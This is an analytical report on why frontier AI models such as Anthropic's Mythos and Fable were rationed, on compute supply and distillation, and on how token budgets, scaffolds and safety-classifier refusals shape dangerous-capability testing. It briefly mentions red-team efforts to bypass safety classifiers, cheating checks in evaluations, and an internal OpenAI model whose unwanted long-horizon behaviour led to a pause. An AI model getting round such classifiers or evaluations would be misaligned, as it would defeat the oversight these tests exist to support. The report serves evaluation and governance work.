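OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. That was 30 times the input price and 15 times the output price of GPT-4o, the company's standard model. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 very large and compute-intensive, and warned that it had not decided whether to keep the model in the API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Subscribers paying $200 a month therefore got GPT-4.5 about a week before those paying $20.

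On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said the model did as well as or better than GPT-4.5 on many important tasks. The company gave developers three months to switch and removed GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14, four and a half months after launching it.

A developer can keep charging a high price for a model only while no cheaper model can do the same work. GPT-4.5 was in a weak position from the start because OpenAI's own o3-mini scored far higher on mathematics and programming tests at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI's warning at launch also made the withdrawal of GPT-4.5 fairly predictable.

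OpenAI responded to GPT-4.5's high running costs and a shortage of chips by charging a high price and imposing a short wait for access. It never limited the model to a list of approved organisations. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers usually have some other reason for restricting a model to approved users.

### Mythos: from fifty organisations to general release

Anthropic did use such a list for its next class of model:

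| 2026 | What Anthropic offered | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | $25 and $125 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for selected organisations | $10 and $50 |
| June 12 to July 1 | Neither model | |
| July 20 | Fable 5 in the $100 and $200 monthly plans, up to half of the usage limits | Included in the plan |
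| September 1 | Fable 5.1 for everyone, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users | $10 and $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 for everyone, Mythos 5.2 for vetted users | $8 and $40 |

The model became known by accident when Anthropic left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable store, as Nolan (2026) reported on March 26 in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft described a finished model, larger than the company's Opus models and far ahead of any other at hacking. Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that defend software. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes the draft's description of the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and its plan to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic had therefore written down both reasons for a slow release, risk and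 cost, before it released anything.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others through a programme to secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the listed price. That price was five times that of Opus, but it is weak evidence of what the model cost to run because Anthropic was giving away so much of the usage.

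Later that month, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, but the White House objected. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Business customers who pay by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee would have it only until June 22, though Anthropic said it would extend that period "if capacity allows".

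### Which explanation fits which part

Hacking risk best explains why some versions went only to vetted users. A chip shortage best explains the limits on subscriptions, and government action explains the withdrawal in June. Running costs probably delayed the general release, though it is hard to tell by how much.

The strongest evidence that hacking risk affects who gets a model comes from comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5. They are the same model at the same price, so an additional Mythos customer uses as many chips as a Fable customer with the same workload. Neither cost nor chip supply can explain why Anthropic sold one to everyone and the other only to selected organisations. The split continued in November, when *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed the restricted model at the same $8 and $40 as Fable 5.2, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

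The evidence for April to June is weaker because risk and cost both gave Anthropic reason to wait. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, so it had reason to talk about caution rather than a shortage of chips. But it had also done work that would make little sense if cost were the only obstacle. It built classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also paid outsiders to attack them, and over 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal way around them, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

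The price history supports the cost explanation. Anthropic had planned to make the model more efficient before a general release, and about two months after the preview it offered a model of similar or slightly greater ability for 60 per cent less. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* had forecast that Mythos tokens might cost only twice as much as Opus tokens by the end of 2026, once larger groups of linked chips came into service. The price reached that ratio in June. Either Anthropic cut its costs faster than the commenter assumed, or the April price included a large margin that discouraged heavy use. Each model's number of active parameters or measured output per chip would show which explanation is right.

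The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos partly because officials suspected the company was short of chips. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and others believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security as a second reason. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

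The officials were probably right that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used chips equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, against 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.6 million for Google DeepMind. But serving 70 more organisations would have taken only a small share of Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic's credits were shared equally, each of the first 50 or so organisations would get about $2 million worth of use, and 70 more at that rate would use $140 million worth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic was spending about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter alone. The additional use would be about 2 per cent of that, even at list prices. Anthropic's denial therefore seems credible for this expansion, and the company later extended the programme to about 150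 new organisations.

The denial in April is consistent with the "if capacity allows" of June, because serving millions of subscribers is a different task. An additional request brings in more money from a customer who pays by the token but none from a subscriber, so a company short of chips would limit subscribers first, as Anthropic did.

The shortage was not absolute, however. In July, Anthropic gave up its plan to remove Fable 5 from all subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model, and wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free the chips. Customers on the $20 plan still had to buy credits to use Fable 5. By November, Anthropic listed that plan among those with access to Fable 5.2, without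 saying how much use it included. OpenAI's release would have helped an observer predict such a change more than any estimate of Anthropic's capacity.

Government action explains the most abrupt change in availability. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on July 1. Costs and chip supplies do not change enough in three days to make a company withdraw a model from customers who pay by the token. The effect of the White House's objection in April is harder to assess, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when the company would otherwise have added the 70 organisations.

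Other delays also have little to do with cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Astra came out in September, after rumours that it would be released earlier in the summer.

### Supply and demand for tokens

Whether rationing becomes more common depends on how quickly developers add chips compared with how quickly demand for tokens grows. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand for tokens about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise about 2.9-fold each year.

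The tenfold figure comes from two counts of tokens processed, one for Google and one for all providers. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI looked at software engineers. Some Apple engineers could reportedly use $300 worth of tokens a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at one of these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

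The supply estimate, described earlier, runs from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the input. It counts only GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The date at which demand overtakes supply therefore depends heavily on which figures are paired:

- 4 billion tokens of demand and very long inputs: demand is already eight times the supply
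- 4 billion tokens and medium inputs: after about four and a half months
- 200 million tokens and short inputs: after a little more than four years

The growth rates are uncertain too. Some of the growth in demand came from falling prices and from small models that are cheap to run. Tokens are also becoming a worse measure of the work that chips do. In *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, Downing (2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Agents mostly reread text, which lets chips skip most of the arithmetic but still takes up memory. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI thought in May, since it later estimated 4.6-fold growth in a year for agent work. If demand still grew tenfold, it would outgrow that supply by a factor of 2.2 a year.

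Prices give mixed evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent during the year, and that Anthropic had lowered usage limits at busy hours. OpenAI and Google have since raised the prices of their leading models, but Anthropic has cut the price of Fable. A company would have little reason to cut prices in a severe shortage unless its costs had fallen or competitors had forced it to.

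By October, Epoch AI was also estimating how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments to calculate how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The full estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Working day and night, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

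Selling even a fifth of that capacity to run frontier agents at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Developers may therefore be able to run more agents than customers will pay for, although delays in building data centres could postpone this. If there is a surplus, developers will have more reason to release large models widely, since unused chips earn nothing.

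### How developers divide their chips

OpenAI's split between research and serving customers was roughly even in 2025, after research got the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's announcement of these figures gives no such split for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, so applying OpenAI's even split to them is a guess.

The even split also leaves out some customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, which Epoch AI thinks would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total compute, and at most 50 per cent. Because all of that extra compute serves customers, including it raises their share from 50 to 60 per cent, or to 67 per cent at the upper limit.

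Developers can quickly shift chips between research and serving customers because the same chips can often do either. When a new model attracts more customers than expected, the developer can take chips from research, rent more, or limit use. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, about four times as much as a year earlier. When a developer raises usage limits after a large rental agreement, observers can reasonably connect the two. If it raises them without new chips, it has probably taken some from research, unless the model now needs less compute to run.

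### Why a costly model can pay for itself inside

A developer has far fewer staff than customers. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each uses $1,000 worth of an expensive model, at list price, every working day. That is $250 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute by late 2026. If the company spent $40 billion a year on compute and half of that went on research, the model would cover its cost by making the research just over 1 per cent more productive. The actual cost would be lower, because the company pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price.

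A model with few users normally costs more per token, but agents largely remove that problem. If each of the 1,000 researchers runs 50 agents, they make 50,000 requests at a time, far more than the 869 needed to keep a rack busy in the Kimi example.

The work a model does can also be worth much more than its tokens cost. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 migrated a 50-million-line code base in a day for the payments company Stripe, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. For a team of five engineers who each cost $15,000 a month, two months of work would cost $150,000, enough to buy 3 billion output tokens at launch prices. An AI developer can make the same comparison for its own engineers, but outsiders don't see the result.

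Internal use is growing very fast in at least one company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year, so growth will have to slow soon. The figure also measures usage, which may be growing faster than the value of the resulting work.

Internal use can give a developer an advantage that it would lose by selling the model. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic employees informally estimated that Mythos made their research about four times as fast, while an estimate by Greenblatt put the speed-up at 1.55 times. Both figures are second-hand guesses. The post also says that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's machine-learning abilities so that competitors couldn't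 use it to speed up their own work, and later softened the measures. If that is right, the public and internal versions of a model can differ in the ability that matters most to the developer.

A developer can also recover the cost of running an expensive model by using it to train a cheaper one, a process called distillation. The expensive model (the teacher) writes example answers, and the developer trains the cheaper model (the student) on them. Suppose the teacher writes 10 billion tokens at a running cost of $50 per million, or $500,000 in all, and the student costs $10 per million to run. Each million tokens served by the student instead of the teacher saves $40, so the savings cover the cost of the examples after 12.5 billion tokens. A student that serves 100 billion tokens a day reaches that point in three hours. This calculation leaves out the cost of training the student, but the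 savings from a popular product would cover that too.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, and said publicly that one of its teachers was Behemoth, an unreleased model with 288 billion. By the 2N rule, each Maverick token takes about one-seventeenth as much arithmetic as a Behemoth token.

Companies rarely describe their teacher models so plainly. Mythos Preview may have helped to train the cheaper models that followed it. The fall in price is consistent with this, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from the effect of better software, newer chips or a smaller profit margin. Anthropic clearly thinks its models' outputs would be useful to others, since one of Fable 5's classifiers screens for attempts to copy the model by distillation and sends those requests to Opus 4.8.

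Overseers should therefore expect the best internal model to be ahead of the best public one, which matters for laws that place duties on internal use. Anthropic had finished training Mythos by March 26 and released the first model of that class to the public on June 9, so the public release came at least 75 days after training ended.

### Ord's predictions against 2026

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, made several predictions about what would happen if progress came to depend more on inference compute. Three concern who gets to use the most capable models.

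#### Fewer copies at once

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. If the model's capability comes from a large training run, the developer can run many copies. Ord reasoned that if each copy instead needs a lot of inference compute to reach the same level, the developer can run fewer of them, and a newly trained human-level system will have less effect at first.

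The October estimate is consistent with the direction of this argument, since the same chips could run 11 to 58 times fewer frontier agents than copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the limit is much weaker than that ratio suggests. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of the chips in the October estimate, half of them used for inference, could run between 1.7 and 8.6 million frontier agents at once. The estimate includes chips that manufacturers have yet to deliver, so the limit is tighter now than it will be at the end of 2027.

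Longer reasoning reduces the number of finished tasks more directly than it reduces the number of copies that can run. Fable 5.1's token use varies 11-fold across effort settings, so an agent at the highest setting would finish roughly an eleventh as many tasks as one at the lowest, if both ran at the same speed. A developer can therefore run millions of agents and still have to choose which problems get the longest reasoning.

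#### Expensive first systems

Ord also expected that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. In that case, the public would know about these systems for a while before they became cheap enough to spread through the economy.

Li and Bye's figures imply a rough price of $9 to $92 for an hour of a frontier agent's work. A fifth of 33 to 171 million agents, working every hour of the year, would supply 58 to 300 billion hours. The price is the estimated revenue divided by those hours, and it varies with how the low and high ends of the two ranges are paired. This price range overlaps with the hourly pay of office workers in the United States, and an agent may do more in an hour than a person. For tasks that agents can already do well, they seem never to have cost far more than people for long.

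None of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own tasks met its standard for an employee, so the test is still incomplete for the most demanding work. A system that meets that standard could cost much more at first, though this period may be short. The price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60 per cent in about two months, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. The newest models are still expensive to use at full effort. Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, even though its tokens are cheaper.

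#### Repeated amplification and distillation

The third prediction concerns the loop of amplification and distillation that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero. With a language model, the amplification comes from long reasoning instead of a search through moves, and distillation trains the next version to reach the same answers with less reasoning. Ord thought a company could make rapid progress by using inference compute internally in this way, though it was unclear how far the loop could go with language models.

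If the distillation loop is working, new models should do at low effort what older ones needed high effort to do. Some results fit this prediction. GPT-5.2 at low effort matched o4-mini on FrontierMath with about an eighth of the tokens. At its lowest setting, Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index with 13 million tokens, while Fable 5 needed about 85 million to score 62. Fable 5.2 fits less well, because reviewers found it less efficient at low and medium effort. None of these comparisons can show whether the gains came from distillation, a larger model or better training data.

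The loop also has an advantage in Go that it lacks in most work, because every game has a clear winner. Mathematics and programming come close, since a computer can check a proof or run a test. A business plan or a legal opinion is harder to check, so longer reasoning may produce a more confident mistake, and distillation would then train the next model to make the same mistake more quickly.

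## Deciding how much computing to spend on testing a model

Testers have to decide how long to let a model work before stopping it, and this choice can change the result several-fold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

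### What a score describes

Both tests used the same model. A score measures a model's performance with a particular effort setting, token budget, number of attempts, and set of tools. Without those details, nobody can compare the score with another.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that changing only the effort setting raised Claude Fable 5.1's score on the Intelligence Index from 58 to 66. The number of attempts can matter more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. With 5 million tokens in total, one long run solved 42 per cent of the questions on average, while ten runs sharing the same total solved 61 per cent, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. Models that could revise their answers gained 9 points over their first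 submission when they weren't told whether they were right, and 25 points when they were.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of agent set-ups in which the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The non-profit METR (2026), which tests AI agents, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it scored the runs.

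### How scores rise with the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. Within an attempt, the model could keep submitting new answers, and when its record of earlier steps grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from that. The table compares these limits with the usual budgets in published tests. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

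| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| HLE (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
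| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible because the budget there rose by only about a third. Its curve is almost as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

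AISI reports a larger gain, about 25 per cent, for the two software tests between 1 and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because published software tests already allow large budgets, so the table leaves out most of the improvement, which comes at smaller budgets.

In hacking tests, the useful range of token budgets extends further. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

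Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks more reliably, but don't consistently use fewer tokens. A small fixed budget therefore understates the newest models' abilities the most. AISI estimates that the best models have a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

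Other evidence seems to conflict with this. Hugging Face cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, in which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every release period. But an effort setting mainly affects how much a model reasons at each step, while a token budget limits the whole job. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per step throughout and varied only the total budget. An agent can benefit greatly from taking more steps even if it gains little from reasoning longer at each one.

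### Choosing the budgets

A tester can choose budgets in five steps:

1. Decide whose use the test stands for: an ordinary customer, a business running agents, a well-funded attacker or the developer's own staff.
2. Estimate what that user could spend on one task, and convert the sum into tokens.
3. Test at several budgets up to that amount, each a fixed multiple of the one before.
4. Plot the success rate against the logarithm of the budget, so that every doubling takes up the same width.
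5. Report whether the curve has flattened. If it is still rising, the score is a lower bound.

The cost of a person doing the same work is a useful guide for setting a test's computing budget. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Giving every task the same budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that costs may rise because models are taking on bigger jobs, or because they are using more computing relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Setting the budget as a share of the human cost helps distinguish these two causes. If an expert charges $150 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $1,200, and a budget of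 one-tenth of that would be $120.

The third step can take less computing than expected, because one long run can supply the results for all the smaller budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best answer. A run that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million. METR (2026) cautions that this method is valid only if the model would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. Someone who has a week for a job plans it differently from someone who has a day, so ideally the tester does a separate run for each budget and tells the model what its budget is.

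McFadyen and colleagues also give a test for whether the curve has flattened. They divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, to get points per tenfold increase. They treat the curve as nearly flat if the result is below 1 point. A model whose score rises from 57 to 60 per cent over the last doubling is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its test stopped too early.

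A flat curve still needs interpreting, because a time limit or poor handling of long histories can produce one even if the model could have continued usefully. In The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off apparently because it could get no further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, apparently did so because it had already completed most of the steps.

A small budget is sometimes the right choice. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when comparing their time horizons, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. The resulting scores can be used to rank models but shouldn't be used as evidence that a model is safe. *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, argues for publishing curves of performance against computing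 instead of single scores, and for basing companies' safety frameworks on realistic use of large amounts of computing.

### A worked bill

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can carry out one hacking task, and tries four budgets with ten runs at each.

The average price per token depends on the mix of tokens. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with 90 per cent off for reading input from the cache and 25 per cent extra for storing it there. If 95 per cent of an agent's tokens are cached input, 4 per cent are new input that it stores and 1 per cent are output, a million tokens cost 95 cents for cached input, 50 cents for new input and 50 cents for output, or about $2 in total. The table assumes that each run uses its whole budget, and the successes in it are invented.

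| Budget per run | Cost of ten runs | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $20 | 0 | none |
| 4 million | $80 | 2 | $40 |
| 16 million | $320 | 5 | $64 |
| 64 million | $1,280 | 6 | $213 |

The total cost is $1,700, three-quarters of which is for the largest budget. If the tester took the results for the smaller budgets from the records of the ten longest runs, the total would be at most $1,280. Pricing every token as output would have given $42,500, so the mix of token types affects the cost far more than small differences between list prices do.

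Irregular proposes using cost per success to choose a testing budget. As the budget grows, cost per success falls at first because very short runs rarely succeed, then rises as longer runs use more tokens on attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point, which here is at 4 million tokens. That is a good guide to the budget a cost-conscious user would choose, but testing only at that budget understates what the model can do, since it succeeds three times as often at 64 million tokens.

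Ten runs are also too few to show whether the curve has flattened. The difference between five and six successes could easily be chance. Even if none of ten long runs succeeded in the second half of its budget, the true rate of late successes could be as high as 26 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Testers get around this by using many tasks, but a hundred tasks like this one would cost $170,000.

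### Repeated attempts

A user who fails once can try again. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k fail is that number multiplied by itself k times. Taking the success rates in the worked example as exact, a user with $128 could divide 64 million tokens in four ways:

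| Attempts | Chance of success for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 million tokens | 60% | 60% |
| 4 of 16 million | 50% | 94% |
| 16 of 4 million | 20% | 97% |
| 64 of 1 million | 0% | 0% |

Short attempts are the best use of the money as long as they are long enough to succeed. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, that minimum length varied widely. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on HLE, but not until 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did better with a single long run even at the highest budget.

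The formula often fails when p is an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example with GPT-5, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about 50 per cent, so the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 99.9 per cent of the tasks. The actual figure would be about two-thirds, because further attempts don't help with tasks the model never solves. The tester has to apply the formula to each task separately and average the results.

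The same error makes a model look less reliable than it is when every attempt has to succeed. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test in which success fell from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when the model had to succeed eight times in a row. If each attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the second figure would be under 2 per cent.

One attempt can also affect the next. In an attack on a real company, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. A model that continues from its own failed answer tends to repeat it. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92 per cent of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving much the same answer.

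Finally, the user has to recognise the successful attempt. Without an automatic check, the common ways of picking an answer stop improving after several hundred attempts, according to research that METR cites.

### What whole test suites cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine tests, or less than $2 a run. Each result came from a single run per task, and Hugging Face calculates that running each task eight times would bring the cost to about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce the results of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one pass and more than $75,000 for eight.

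Frontier models raise these costs further. Artificial Analysis (2026) paid about $2,200 to run HLE alone with Claude Fable 5, the most it had paid for any model on that test. The Decoder reports that running the full Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8.

Large token budgets multiply the cost further. If every run in the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 330 billion tokens, or $660,000 at $2 per million. The actual figure was lower because most runs stopped early. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. Developers can easily afford that, but Hugging Face warns that university groups, journalists and even government institutes are now limited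 more by money than by technical ability.

Testers can save some computing by dropping tasks. For simple question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut the computing 100- to 200-fold and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best published saving is 2- to 3.5-fold, from keeping only tasks that past models solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. But this drops the hardest tasks, which are the ones a large budget is most likely to make solvable. To measure a model's limits, a tester would do better to run every task on a modest budget and then spend the rest of the money on the tasks the model failed.

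Time can limit testing as much as money does. METR makes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. The runs should take a day, but with restarts, checks for cheating and a review of whether the token budget was large enough, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### When the deployed agent gets more than the tested one

A careful test can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, describes a security agent built on a fairly small model. When tested alone with a standard computing budget, the model scores below the level considered dangerous. The company that deploys it then adds tools for running code and searching the web. The agent uses hundreds of model calls to work through a target's possible weak points, look up newly published flaws and try out attacks.

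The case is hypothetical, and Caparelli Piochi reports no experiment with such an agent. But AISI's results make it plausible. In a test of The Last Ones that stopped at 10 million tokens, no model would have completed the attack, although some could with more tokens.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call, test for dangerous capabilities at the maximum budget available in deployment, and keep full records of reasoning in high-risk uses. The first proposal is too narrow for agents because a limit on each call doesn't limit the number of calls. McFadyen and colleagues got large gains by raising only the total budget. A declaration would need to cover the tokens, attempts and tools available for a whole task.

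These proposals would be technical annexes to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the current code, developers of the most capable models should draw out a model's abilities as fully as realistic attackers could. The code lists adjusting the compute used at test time as one way to do this. Developers should also give evaluators enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. But the code doesn't specify how many tokens to use, so two companies could follow it and still test with very different numbers of tokens.

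### Models that outsiders can't fully test

Even with unlimited money, testers may be unable to test the right model. In Anthropic's apps, for example, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's safety classifiers flagged. Testers using the API got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8.

The way testers handled refusals could change a model's ranking. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18 per cent, the second highest. When refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56 per cent, in 94th place. The difference suggests that Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

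On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 per cent on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The software recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed it.

The blended score measures what customers will get. An overseer worried about hacking or biology needs a score for the model without its classifiers, because they block the questions that matter for those risks. Mythos 5 came without those limits, but testers couldn't buy it.

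Anthropic's data retention terms also led the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, to decline to run its private test. Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days, so running the test would have meant handing over the questions. Anthropic later released Opus 5 without data retention, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a result for it on ARC-AGI-3, one of the foundation's tests.

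Outsiders sometimes get versions of a model that nobody can buy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version METR calls "railfree" and access to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

Outside evaluators can have little time to test a model. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June before the US government forced its withdrawal, and METR's evaluation takes one to two weeks. Models used only inside a company are even harder for outside evaluators to access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the assessment covered only one month.

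Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and was using internally on a limited scale. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI notes that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Testing how a model behaves, as well as what it can do, therefore requires long runs.

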